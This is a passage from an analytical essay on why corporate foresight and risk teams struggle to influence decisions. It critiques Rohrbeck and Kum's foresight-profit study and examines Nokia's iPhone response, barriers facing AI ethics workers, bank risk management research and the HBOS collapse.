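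The firms' starting profits are a more serious problem for the migration result than chance. In 2008 vigilant firms tended to have lower profits than the rest, so they had more room to rise, while a firm already at the top could only stay there or fall. Unusually good and bad results also tend to drift back towards the average. Some of the gap between 40% and 9% would therefore appear even if foresight had no effect. But drift alone would only bring the two groups level, and by 2015 the vigilant firms were ahead.

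Some firms are also missing from the migration test. The researchers had about 30 vigilant firms in 2008, but the test's percentages fit a sample of only 20: eight that rose, eleven that stayed and one that fell. If the other ten had all fallen, more vigilant firms would have fallen than risen, though nothing suggests that this worst case happened. A firm may lack data for 2015 because it failed or a rival bought it, and a study of foresight should include those outcomes.

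The growth figures depend on even fewer firms. The four groups' averages can produce an overall average of 25% only if at most 16 of the 42 firms were vigilant, and there were probably about ten if vulnerable firms were equally common. If one of ten firms grew by 500% and the other nine by only 28%, the average would still be 75%. The starting date also matters because share prices were falling sharply in 2008, and a firm whose price had already collapsed when the researchers took their first reading would show more growth by 2015.

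The case histories illustrate the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose firms that had followed the predicted pattern. One firm, a chemicals supplier, earned 40% of its revenue from graphite electrodes. It did not foresee that these would become a cheap, standard product, and it went from outperforming to underperforming. Including vigilant firms that declined or unprepared firms that improved would have challenged the theory more.

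Having one respondent per firm makes the scores less reliable, especially since some respondents worked in foresight and were rating their own field. But this probably did not create the main result, because the 2015 profit figures came from a financial database, and a manager who overrated the firm in 2008 could not have inflated them.

Rohrbeck also had a commercial interest in the subject. He founded Rohrbeck Heger, a foresight consultancy, with Tobias Heger in 2014, about three years before he and Kum submitted the paper. The paper's author notes mention Rohrbeck's earlier jobs at Volkswagen and Deutsche Telekom and Kum's work at Deloitte, but not the consultancy, and the paper has no statement of competing interests. A short biography, SOIF's *René Rohrbeck*, does mention that he was a partner in a Berlin consultancy and had advised more than 50 top management teams.

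The researchers chose the scoring rules, the 15% threshold and the cases, and a favourable result helps to sell foresight advice. This interest does not make the numbers wrong, but a repeat of the study by researchers with no financial interest in the result, who published their rules in advance, would be stronger evidence than another survey by the same group.

### Did foresight cause the profits?

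Rohrbeck and Kum argue that good management does not explain the link between foresight and profit, because if it did, firms with better foresight would already have been more profitable in 2008, and they were not. They also measured foresight seven years before the final results, so profits in 2015 cannot have paid for the practices of 2008.

This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it does not rule out that some firms were already investing for the long term in many ways. Heavy research spending, for example, would reduce profits in 2008 and might raise them by 2015. If such firms also tended to employ foresight staff, foresight would appear to raise profits even if the research spending had caused the whole increase. The researchers recommend using larger samples and accounting for research spending, past performance and ownership, which their own sample was too small to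 allow.

They also acknowledge that the case histories cannot show what caused what, although their conclusion calls the overall evidence strong. A fairer reading is that vigilant firms probably did better in this sample, by an uncertain amount and for reasons that may include foresight. A team that promised its managers a 33% increase in profits would be claiming far more than the evidence supports.

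### Success can weaken the case for a team

In 2008 the most profitable firms were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. The press release left out this result, which matters most for a team's survival.

Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that firms that were doing well saw no need to prepare. They cite earlier research by Chen, which found that firms spent more on research when they expected returns below their aspirations, and invested less when they were doing well. Two other explanations are possible. Foresight and the projects that follow from it cost money, which lowers profits for a while. Or firms may have turned to foresight because they were already in trouble. A comparison within a single year cannot separate these explanations.

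In his 2024 talk, Rohrbeck listed both good and bad results among five reasons that firms prepare poorly. Growing firms ask why they should bother with the medium and long term, while firms under financial pressure cut whatever is not urgent. A foresight team may therefore be safest in a firm that is worried but not desperate. Similarly, Gaba and Bhattacharya found that firms were least likely to end a venture unit when their innovation was close to the level they aspired to.

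If foresight does help, its success could put the team at risk. Ma found something like this among venture units, which tended to close once the parent company's own research picked up.

Rohrbeck and Kum scored the firms' practices only once, so their data cannot show whether this happens to foresight teams. Scoring the same firms again in 2015 would have shown whether those that had risen kept up their foresight or let it lapse.

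The study also measured practices, not teams. None of the 35 questions about practices asked whether the firm had a separate foresight team, how old it was or who it reported to. One asked whether every employee was responsible for noticing early signs of change. A firm that closed its team and gave that duty to all employees could have scored higher on that question. Several of the successful firms in the case histories had foresight units or scouting teams, but the researchers do not report how long these lasted.

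### Seven years is a long time to wait

Rohrbeck and Kum chose a seven-year interval and did not look for a payoff in between. Some of the benefit may have come after two years, and some after 2015. But their study is the best-known evidence that foresight pays, and a team that relies on it is asking managers to wait seven years.

Many chief executives do not stay long enough to see the result. Those who left listed companies in 2025 had served 7.1 years on average, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*. *When Stable CEO Turnover Masks a Deeper Risk* (Ekdahl, 2026) reports that the average rose to 9.0 years in the first half of 2026. Even that leaves little time, because few teams start on a chief executive's first day. If every chief executive served exactly nine years, only teams founded in the first two would reach their seventh anniversary under the same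 chief executive. A team founded at a random point in the tenure would have a 22% chance of doing so, or about 1% if the tenure were 7.1 years.

New chief executives may set up teams early, which would improve these odds. But the person who pays for a foresight team is often a less senior executive who hopes for promotion within a few years, and tenure figures for chief executives don't cover executives at that level.

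A team that waits seven years for its payoff has to survive about seven annual budgets. If its chance of surviving each one were 90%, its chance of surviving all seven would be about 48%. If foresight teams closed as fast as Ma's venture units, half of which closed within five years, about 38% would still be open after seven years.

Rohrbeck and Ram explain why managers find it hard to wait for the benefits of foresight. Firms often tie pay to annual targets and promotions to current financial results. A manager whose job is to champion today's product is unlikely to ask whether the firm should replace it. They also say that less prepared firms may be better at maximising short-term profit. If so, a manager who cuts foresight may look right for several years, and may have moved to another job by the time the cut starts to harm the firm.

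Even after seven years, many teams would have no obvious benefit to show. More than half of the vigilant firms in the migration test ended in the same performance group they started in. Some were already at the top, and foresight may have kept them there. It may also have saved others from a fall. But a finance director comparing the firm with its rivals would have seen no change in its position, and could not have seen how it would have done without foresight.

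### What large firms use foresight for

Most teams therefore need some other way to justify themselves in the meantime, usually by helping to set goals and measure performance. Those were the main uses of foresight work at companies with internal teams, according to *Winning combinations when executing strategic foresight within an organization* (Schwarz, Wach and Schropp, 2024), which surveyed 400 companies in the United States and Europe with at least 10,000 employees each. Its "winning combinations" are the arrangements that executives mentioned most often, and the researchers did not test whether these led to better results.

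Warnings were much less prominent. *By using strategic foresight, leaders are staying focused on opportunity* (Schwarz and Wach, 2023) reports earlier results from the same survey, which asked executives which of 14 possible benefits of foresight they had seen. The most common answers concerned competitors, innovation, new markets and long-term planning, while anticipating global risks and disruptions did not make the top ten. This fits the impression from Rohrbeck and Gemünden's interviews that colleagues see foresight mostly as a source of opportunities.

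The same survey found large differences between industries. Overall, 39% of companies had done foresight work continuously over the previous year, compared with 56% of carmakers and 22% of finance and insurance companies. Schwarz and Wach suggest that the long life of a car model may be one reason for the carmakers' higher figure, much as long-lived oilfields may have helped Shell's planners.

*Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* (Schwarz and Kleine, 2025) reports a survey that covered staffing more directly. The respondents were 400 senior executives at companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

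| Question | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Have a dedicated foresight unit with its own budget and staff | 42% |
| Place foresight inside existing departments | 36% |
| Use foresight to set goals | 81% |
| Use it for adaptive, long-term strategic planning | 43% |
| Use it for exploratory events | 40% |
| Plan between three and ten years ahead | About 64% |
| Plan more than ten years ahead | 1.2% |

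So dedicated units are common at very large companies, though far from universal. Units that specialise in one kind of outside threat seem to be rarer. BCG (2026) reported that fewer than 20% of companies had a dedicated geopolitics department.

Schwarz and Kleine warn that foresight inside an existing department competes with its other tasks and may end up serving current operations. The 42% and 36% come from one survey and do not show how many companies moved from one arrangement to the other or what happened to the staff.

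Between 97% and 99% of the executives surveyed agreed that foresight helped their company to learn, understand customers' needs and identify new customers. Agreeing commits an executive to nothing, and because almost all of them agreed, the answers can't be used to tell a valued team from one that is about to close. The figures on actual use are more informative. Fewer than half of the same companies used foresight for adaptive long-term planning.

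Colleagues who get help with their annual goals from a foresight team will miss its work the next year if it stops, which isn't true of a thirty-year scenario. But this help takes time away from studying the more distant future, so a team can become useful enough to survive and end up doing little foresight.

It is probably better to build long-range work into routines that managers cannot easily skip. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) argue that scenario planning lasts when a company links it to its other processes. They note that at Shell this took training, coordination and a redesigned planning system, as well as support from senior leaders.

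That kind of link still seems to be unusual. Rohrbeck's 2023–24 benchmarking found that foresight staff struggled to reach and engage colleagues in their own organisations, and that their connection to strategy and acquisitions needed improvement. Three BCG consultants, Backler, Iny and Turner, reached a similar view in 2026 after surveying executives at 500 organisations. Their paper, *What Companies that Excel at Strategic Foresight Do Differently*, found that foresight exercises were common but that most were simple and patchy or rarely changed decisions. In a summary for BCG's research institute, Backler and colleagues associate a move from standard to advanced foresight with a 5% improvement in financial performance, far below 33%, based on what the companies reported about themselves.

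## Why do warnings fail to change decisions?

The person who first raises a warning usually has no power to act on it. The warning has to reach a manager who can delay a launch or move money, and it may pass through several other people on the way. Rohrbeck and Gemünden reviewed earlier research on why firms respond too late to outside change. They found three types of cause: the growing speed of change, "ignorance" (the firm fails to take in the change), and "inertia" (the firm knows about the change but does not respond).

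### Four places where a warning can stop

Analysts have to choose where to look, so they can easily miss changes that begin elsewhere. Firms that plan by the financial year may also not look far enough ahead to respond in time.

Even if an analyst notices the change, middle managers may filter the news before passing it on. Some do so to protect their own business unit, and a warning may well have to go through the manager whose product it threatens.

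Warnings can fail because executives receive more information than they have time to judge. A warning can also reach a manager who does not understand it or lacks the authority to act on it.

Executives may understand a warning and still be too committed to the existing business to act on it. Large firms are reluctant to launch anything that would take sales from the products that earn their money. Their operations in many countries and ties to many suppliers also slow any change.

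These four failures would leave different traces inside a firm.

| Where the warning stops | What the firm's records would show |
|---|---|
| Nobody detects the change | No report mentions it |
| Middle managers filter it | The analyst's draft contains the warning, but the executives' version does not |
| Executives have no time to judge it | Executives received the warning, but the minutes contain no discussion of it |
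| The firm is too committed to act | Executives discussed and accepted the warning, but no plan or budget changed |

Small losses at each point add up. If each of the four points let through 80% of the sound warnings that reached it, only 41% would get past all four, although everyone could truthfully say they had let most warnings through. The points also affect each other in practice. A middle manager who knows that executives are committed to a product may not bother to forward bad news about it.

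This makes it hard to blame a famous failure on one point. Rohrbeck and Gemünden cite an article about Kodak and digital photography as their source for filtering by middle managers. *Translating foresight insights into action* (Kemppainen, 2026), a master's thesis on large Finnish companies, instead uses Kodak as an example of commitment. Kodak invented the first digital camera in the 1970s but held back because digital photography threatened its profitable film business, and it went bankrupt in 2012.

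### What Nokia knew about the iPhone

Nokia got past most of these points and still failed. Its share of world smartphone sales fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010, while Apple's rose from 3% to 16%, and Nokia later left the phone business. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) covers the years from 2005 to 2010 and draws on 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

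Nokia detected the threat early. Its staff knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had good specifications for it. A middle manager pointed out in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens in development. The chief executive agreed and forwarded the email to his subordinates, asking them to act. According to a manager who worked close to him, he then followed up at every executive group meeting. Vuori and Huy saw confidential documents from the time confirming that top managers had made the matter a high priority.

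The warning that failed was that Nokia's own software staff could not build a phone to match the iPhone in the time top managers allowed. Top managers did not grasp this until it was too late. Telling executives about a competitor is a foresight team's job, but warning them that their own project is in trouble is closer to a risk team's job and means criticising a plan they have already approved.

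### Two kinds of fear

Vuori and Huy think the two groups of managers behaved as they did because they feared different things. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. They knew that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, was inferior to Apple's and that a replacement would take years. But saying so in public could have wrecked sales of Nokia's existing phones, and an executive who missed the quarterly targets could expect to lose their job very soon.

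Nokia's middle managers mostly feared people inside the company. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at staff, and one executive vice president pounded a table hard enough to send fruit flying. Reorganisations forced people to reapply for jobs at Nokia. Managers also feared that colleagues in other units might retaliate if someone exposed those units' problems in front of the chief executive. Many managers lived in Finland, where few other employers could offer anything comparable.

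Few of Nokia's middle managers were as worried about Apple as the top managers were. Nokia's phones were selling in huge numbers, and several middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile internet of the day. Top managers encouraged this view by playing down Apple and Google in public.

### How the bad news softened

Top managers responded to the iPhone by demanding new phones faster. Middle managers often accepted deadlines they privately thought impossible, partly because units that promised an early product got the resources. When the work fell behind, some kept quiet, hoping another unit would have to admit a delay first. One manager recalled that a supervisor told staff to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better, then presented the chart to senior executives.

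Nokia's executives could not easily tell when such reports were wrong, because none of them was a software expert. One remembered that products came out a year or two late but in conversation were always a month or two from completion. As a result, nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. If a phone is 18 months from completion and its software needs six months of repairs, there is time to make them, but a manager who hears "two months" will think they would delay the launch. Nokia therefore kept putting effort into new phone models while their operating system grew harder to maintain.

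A few people did object. One manager who told top managers what was feasible lost some responsibilities, while others who promised more won top managers' trust. A software leader who had little to fear because he had earned millions of euros at Nokia spoke bluntly to top managers, but a colleague said they sidelined him. Removing the fear would not have helped much if executives still preferred to listen to optimists.

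### Was fear really to blame?

The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew Nokia had lost. Fear is also a convenient explanation for both groups, since top managers can say their subordinates misled them and middle managers can say they had no choice.

To guard against hindsight bias, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and looked for documents from the time. A newspaper article from 2007 and a book written in 2008 both described fear at Nokia, so the interviewees did not invent it afterwards. But this does not show that fear caused the failure.

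The researchers also presented their explanation to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 agreed. They then sent a summary to 331 managers who had worked at Nokia in those years and especially invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. That is encouraging, but we know little about the views of the 294 who did not reply.

Self-interest could explain much of the same behaviour. If early promises bring in resources, an ambitious manager who is unafraid will make them too. Vuori and Huy put this possibility to some of the managers. One answered that he had known the delay would hurt him more later, and compared his silence to putting off a visit to the dentist. This supports the idea that fear played a part, although people can misjudge their own motives.

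Apple is a harder case for the theory because, by Vuori and Huy's own account, Steve Jobs also frightened his middle managers and worried a great deal about competitors, yet Apple built the iPhone. They suggest that the difference was Jobs's technical knowledge. He worked so closely on the product that his staff could not easily mislead him about it. If that is right, fear did so much damage at Nokia because the executives could not check what they were told.

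INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Killed Nokia?*, Vuori and Huy's summary of their research for managers, rejects the common explanations that Nokia's technology was inferior, that the company was complacent and that its leaders did not see the iPhone coming. Their evidence clearly contradicts only the last. Interviewees called Symbian's design antiquated, and the middle managers' confidence in Nokia's phones looks a lot like complacency. The magazine INTHEBLACK notes that Vuori and Huy do not claim fear was the only factor.

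Commitment to the existing business also played a part. One top manager at Nokia admitted he had believed the optimistic reports partly because the alternative, buying software from another company and making only the hardware, was "horrible." Samsung adopted Google's Android software and prospered.

Nokia's leaders later became more open. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) covers the company until 2013, as it moved from phones to network equipment. According to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, a new board took over in 2012 and got top managers to voice opinions they had suppressed. By then the phone business was in obvious trouble, which probably made unwelcome opinions easier to express.

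### Warnings can also stop in small, friendly firms

Nokia was a huge company with some frightening executives, but junior staff can struggle to be heard in much gentler companies too. *Cultivating strategic foresight in practice* draws on 26 interviews and 20 observations at three British software firms with 20 to 150 employees. Where teams were loosely organised, junior staff had useful ideas about a product's direction. At the firm called Mercury, for example, a developer who was bored with checking dates page by page thought of a general tool that customers could adapt to their own rules. The managers gave the developer freedom to build it.

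Where rank mattered more, people learned to keep quiet. An employee of another firm, Kemitech, said that a senior person's idea would go through even if it was misconceived, so there was no point in suggesting anything unusual. A Mercury tester said that developers postponed concerns they considered minor to the next development cycle. Some employees complained only to colleagues who already agreed with them, which avoided an argument but meant that the decision-maker never heard the objection. The study calls this a "benevolent conspiracy".

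Both the tester and the clearest example of a benevolent conspiracy came from Mercury, the most flexible of the three firms, so a relaxed hierarchy evidently does not guarantee that people listen to each other. The study defines foresight broadly to include suggestions for products already in development, and it did not check whether the ideas that managers ignored would have worked.

### Three barriers for AI ethics workers

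Ali and colleagues found little open opposition to AI ethics in technology companies. Of their 25 interviews, 21 were with people who did ethics work and four were with other machine-learning staff. The ethics workers mostly described product teams as agreeable and happy to help. Even so, the ethics workers' warnings often failed to change the product, and the researchers identify three barriers that explain why.

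The first reason is that firms prioritise product launches. Leaders chose launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money available before each launch. An ethics worker who found a flawed dataset might have to persuade the product team to pay for a new one from its own budget. The researchers also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that each team had its own standards and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

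Another barrier is that the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure, while companies reward staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users. Engineers who tried fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. Ethics workers then spent time devising measures when they could have been improving products. One ethics worker had been advised early on that a single company-wide ethics target, endorsed by the chief executive, would change everything.

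Constant reorganisation is the remaining barrier. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what the company had already tried. Nokia's managers saw reorganisations mainly as a threat to their jobs. Most ethics workers had no authority of their own, so they relied on contacts to get anything done, and they lost those contacts when the company reorganised.

Because they relied on goodwill, the ethics workers also put more effort into product teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. Their warnings may therefore have been least likely to reach the products that most needed them.

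### Why the risk falls on individuals

If no procedure calls for objections, an employee who raises one does so by personal choice and bears the consequences personally. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Her colleagues' promotions depended on meeting launch dates and targets, so anyone who delayed a product could damage other people's careers as well as their own.

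Another interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company and later left. He realised that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. He also thought that the people companies asked to deliver such news were often too junior to make the decision.

Ali and colleagues argue that this burden is heaviest for people from marginalised groups. Some had experienced discrimination and felt obliged to speak up, but they also had more to lose. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported, as evidence of the danger. Ethics workers expected companies to punish people for objecting, which could be enough to keep some of them quiet, although the interviews cannot show how often such punishment happens.

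A regular review would make objecting part of somebody's job. The few interviewees whose companies had one mostly liked it, although formal powers cause problems too. Others had mixed feelings about checklists but said they could at least alert an expert, who would then talk to the product team. Rohrbeck and Gemünden's "opponent" role is similar. Everyone expected the six-person unit that attended project meetings to criticise projects, so its members did not need to find the courage to do so. Both the foresight manager and the colleagues who used the unit's work rated the practice a success.

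### More routine, but still a low priority

Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022, and company practice has changed since. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies dating from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing often followed a public scandal, and in one of them employers told staff to avoid "public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular testing, in-house tools and oversight committees. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

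Most of the evidence for this trend compares different groups of people in different years, so some of the trend may reflect who took part. Vaast (2025) avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

Yet the complaint that companies give the work low priority appears in more than 120 of the papers, from the earliest to the latest. Both findings can be true, because a company can go from testing nothing to testing every model without allowing any extra time to fix what the tests find. The work has then become routine, but it changes no more decisions than before. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

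The number 120 is a count of papers that mention the problem, not companies that have it, and it does not measure how severe the problem is or whether it is getting worse. Most of the studies are based on interviews, and practitioners in any field tend to think their work deserves more support. Start-ups seem to have even less time for this work than large companies do.

Managers may also be right to ignore some warnings. More than 120 papers report that people who do responsible AI work lack the expertise for it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, so a warning based on their results might not be sound.

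### Which remedies might work?

Deng and colleagues describe four ways in which practitioners try to win more support. The most modest is to make the work easier, with tools that explain their results and fit into the way engineers already build and test models. This should help if the obstacle is a lack of time, but not much if the result is unwelcome, since a company can ignore a test's result however quick the test is.

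Practitioners also argue that responsible AI pays in the long run by building customers' trust, improving the company's reputation and lowering legal costs. Researchers disagree about this argument. Zimmer and colleagues (2022) want companies to make the long-term financial value of responsible AI central to their strategy. Others report that companies adopt fairness tools for publicity, or follow ethical practices only when these suit the business. Practitioners in many of the studies said that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

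The argument from profit works well when a bad product would hurt the company itself. But the critics seem right that it is weak when the product makes money and the harm falls on other people, which is when a warning is most likely to meet resistance.

Customer demand is more concrete. In two of the reviewed studies, work on making models explainable gained support once customers asked for it. But customers mostly ask for what they need themselves, which may do little for people who don't buy the product but are affected by it. Practitioners also point to existing and expected laws. This argument is most persuasive in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Two of the studies recommend ways for staff to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but nobody has settled who would support those staff.

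Researchers on corporate foresight have focused more on how to get findings into the decision process. Kemppainen interviewed two outside experts and five people at four large Finnish companies. She concludes that a company needs committed managers, clear ownership of foresight, suitable structures and a shared idea of what foresight is for, and that analysts must present their findings in concrete terms. These conditions are sensible, but they rest on seven people's accounts, and she did not compare warnings that succeeded with warnings that failed.

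Rohrbeck and Gemünden compared two ways of delivering foresight findings. Most companies that used foresight to start new projects linked it formally to their innovation process. Two relied on the company intranet, mailing lists and a printed report. A formal link ensures that somebody evaluates the idea, but that person may not find it convincing. Sending the idea to everyone reaches more people, but perhaps not the one who could use it. Rohrbeck and Gemünden tentatively recommend doing both.

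Clear ownership is probably the easiest of these conditions to check. A company could assign each serious warning to a named manager, who would have to accept or reject it by a set date and give a reason. The manager could still decide wrongly, but colleagues could no longer postpone a concern from one cycle to the next without rejecting it, as happened with the tester's concern at Mercury.

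## Do rank, independence and a veto protect a risk team?

If firms ignore warnings because the people who raise them have no power, one remedy is to give those people a senior title, a reporting line that avoids the managers they review, or the right to stop a launch. The best data on whether this works comes from banks, because many had risk departments before 2008 and the financial crisis tested them all at about the same time.

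### What the crisis showed about bank risk managers

Researchers have measured the standing of bank risk managers in several ways. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. The index reflects whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how well it paid that officer, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom risk managers reported to. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, used risk managers' pay, reasonably assuming that a firm pays more to the people it listens to.

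| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), 2000–2008, later extended to 1995–2010 | Index of strength and independence | Banks with higher scores were less exposed to very large losses |
| Aebi and colleagues | Up to 372 US banks, 2007–2008 | Whether the chief risk officer reported to the board | Banks where the officer did so performed better in the crisis |
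| Keys and colleagues | US lenders that sold on their subprime mortgages | The risk manager's share of top executives' pay | Lenders with a larger share made somewhat better loans |

All three results support giving risk managers more standing, but they are weaker evidence of how much it helps. For example, the index has no natural unit, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how much it would save by promoting its chief risk officer.

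A bank could do well in a crisis simply because it always takes few risks. The 2013 Journal of Finance version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* partly answers this objection by showing that banks with higher scores also earned a higher return on their assets from 1995 to 2010, when most years were good for banks. That fits Kaplan and Mikes's argument that good risk management pays for itself. Aebi and colleagues' result is more open to the objection because it covers only the crisis.

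### Did strong risk managers make the banks safer?

A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the officer would be a sign of the bank's caution rather than the cause of it. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any trait that stays the same, such as a long tradition of careful lending. They also controlled for size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay depended on performance.

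Comparing the same bank at different times does not remove the effect of traits that change. If a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest loans in the same year, the drop in risk from the sale will look like a result of the promotion.

Causation could also run the other way, since a bank that takes on more risk may need a stronger risk department. That would associate strong departments with more risk, which would hide any benefit they have rather than exaggerate it. Ellul and Yerramilli's result also held when they allowed for this kind of feedback.

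Cautious boards are more likely to confound Aebi and colleagues' comparison. A board that asks the chief risk officer to report to it directly probably wants to hear about risk, and it might have kept the bank out of trouble under any reporting line. Their finding is still useful because it separates reporting to the board from reporting to the chief executive, which matters when the chief executive is the one pushing for growth.

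The natural experiment used by Keys and colleagues tested how lenders behaved when they expected to sell their loans, not how risk managers' pay affected lending. It relied on some loans being easier to sell to investors than very similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. Lenders set their risk managers' pay themselves, and a lender might have paid well because it already cared about the quality of its loans. The study also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, so outside supervision evidently could not replace judgement inside the firm.

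A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers allows a cleaner test, because it applies even to banks that would not have chosen to appoint one. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, notes that such an officer might achieve nothing if banks treat the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance".

### How risk managers gain influence without rank

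Hall, Mikes and Millo's five-year study covered two British banks, given the names Saxon and Anglo. The banks' risk groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), a Harvard Business Review article, explains the difference for managers.

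Saxon's risk managers first looked for important issues, inside and outside the bank, where their expertise might help. They turned what they found into tools, such as a quarterly risk report. Business managers contributed their own knowledge to these tools, but the risk managers kept control of how the tools worked and how the bank used them. They also made sure people without their training could understand the findings. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

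A closely related paper, *From Box-Tickers to Frame-Makers*, shows how a risk manager's standing can grow over time. According to CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists*, the paper follows a risk manager at an unnamed British bank for about a decade. She began in a routine checking role and shared her knowledge in person. A turning point came when she distributed 10,000 booklets that presented her department's view of risk as a view for the whole bank. She then introduced scenario planning and an early warning system.

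The decisive change came when senior management began to refer to these tools at quarterly business reviews, including when judging the performance of division heads. After that, a division head who ignored the early warning system risked being caught out in front of the chief executive. The risk manager had no veto over the divisions, but senior managers, who did have power over them, were putting her questions to the division heads. The system also helped the bank to plan during the credit crisis.

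The researchers thought two conditions made this possible. The tools have to serve something top executives already care about, and the experts who build them have to stay involved in interpreting the results. The second condition protects the team as well as the quality of the advice. If a firm can produce and read the reports without these experts, it can dismiss them to save money and still have the reports.

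Two banks are a small sample. A risk group can also be influential without being right, since an attractive report that misses the main danger can still make the group indispensable. But similar patterns appear in other industries. In *How the enterprise risk management function influences decision-making in the organization*, Meidell and Kaarbøe (2017) studied a large oil and gas company and found that its risk department's influence changed as the department built its own tools. In *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) tracked two chief risk officers, one at a power company and one at a toy manufacturer. Both firms began with off-the-shelf tools and changed them over several years.

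### What independence can cost

A risk group that works this closely with business managers may find it harder to oppose them. A group that keeps its distance has a different problem. Mikes (2011) described it in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, after detailed studies of two other banks and 53 interviews with risk staff at five more.

At the bank she calls Fraser Bank, risk staff believed in numbers. They measured each kind of risk, combined the measurements into totals, and used these to judge the business's performance. This gave them expertise nobody else had and some control over other departments. At Goethebank, risk staff were sceptical of numbers for anything hard to measure. They gave top managers scenarios and expert opinions instead, and deliberately left the boundary between themselves and the business blurred.

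Mikes concluded that the numerical approach was better at creating an independent and distinct department, but that its practitioners had little to contribute, or little wish to, when executives discussed strategic uncertainties that nobody could measure. Risk staff who were sceptical of the numbers had less mystique but more access to executives. Many of the harms that worry risk staff at technology firms are new and have no loss history, so a team that gains its independence by sticking to what it can measure may be absent from the most important conversations.

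### HBOS had the committees

HBOS, the British bank formed when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001, is a good test of whether formal position protects a risk team, because its structure looked sound on paper. It followed the "three lines of defence" model, in which business divisions manage their own risks, a risk department oversees them, and auditors check both. Each of the five divisions had its own risk control committee with at least two independent directors, an arrangement that PwC praised in 2004. Even so, on 1 October 2008 HBOS asked the Bank of England for emergency support because it was close to being unable to pay its debts.

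*The failure of HBOS plc*, a report by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, reports that the bank's risk department came under the group finance director until January 2005. The finance director was also responsible for acquisitions and for helping the chief executive create the business plan. The person in charge of checking the bank's risks therefore had a large part in deciding how fast it should grow.

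HBOS then gave its risk function a clearly higher rank on paper. From January 2006, a group risk director chaired the committees for credit, market, insurance and operational risk, and usually attended at least part of each board meeting.

It made little difference to how the bank made decisions. In early 2005 the board set up a group risk committee to look at how risks in different parts of the bank might add up or spread, but the committee met only once. An executive later told the regulators that the data were too poor for it to do its job, but the minutes record no such discussion and state that the committee should meet every two months.

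Board meetings covered nine to sixteen items in two to three hours, or roughly eight to twenty minutes each, and risk was not a standing item. Directors often settled matters one to one beforehand, so a director with a worry might not know that a colleague shared it. The audit committee, the only board committee concerned with risk, gave the board no formal written assessment of the main risks.

HBOS made its business plan by adding up its divisions' plans, and one executive agreed that this was mostly "an exercise in arithmetic". When the total fell short of the growth the group wanted, head office asked the divisions for more. The bank had no binding limit on how much risk it would take as a group, so a risk director who objected to a plan could not point to a limit that it broke. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, found that those whose boards adopted and monitored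 such limits tended to perform better.

The emphasis on growth also affected executives' careers at HBOS. The bank assessed them against ten qualities, headed "HBOS DNA", which included courage, pace and "a real sense of heroic optimism" but not attention to risk.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards was harsher about the risk staff. In the passages that Bright Law's *Case study* reproduces, it called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" and found that the function had low status compared with the divisions it was supposed to oversee.

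The same inquiry allows a rough comparison between the bank's divisions. Several senior people at head office had worked in retail banking, so they could challenge the retail division, which was more willing to accept this. They knew much less about the corporate, international and treasury divisions and challenged them less. According to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the losses in those three divisions would have made the bank insolvent even without its funding problems.

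Retail lending may just have been safer, so the comparison does not prove that challenge prevented losses. But head office had the same formal authority over all four businesses and used it where it understood the work. At Nokia, too, executives could not check what their software staff told them.

The risk department's position was only part of the problem. The FCA and PRA put the board's own failings first, including its lack of banking experience and a culture that did not balance risk against return, and a stronger risk director would still have reported to that board.

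### Woods's four requirements

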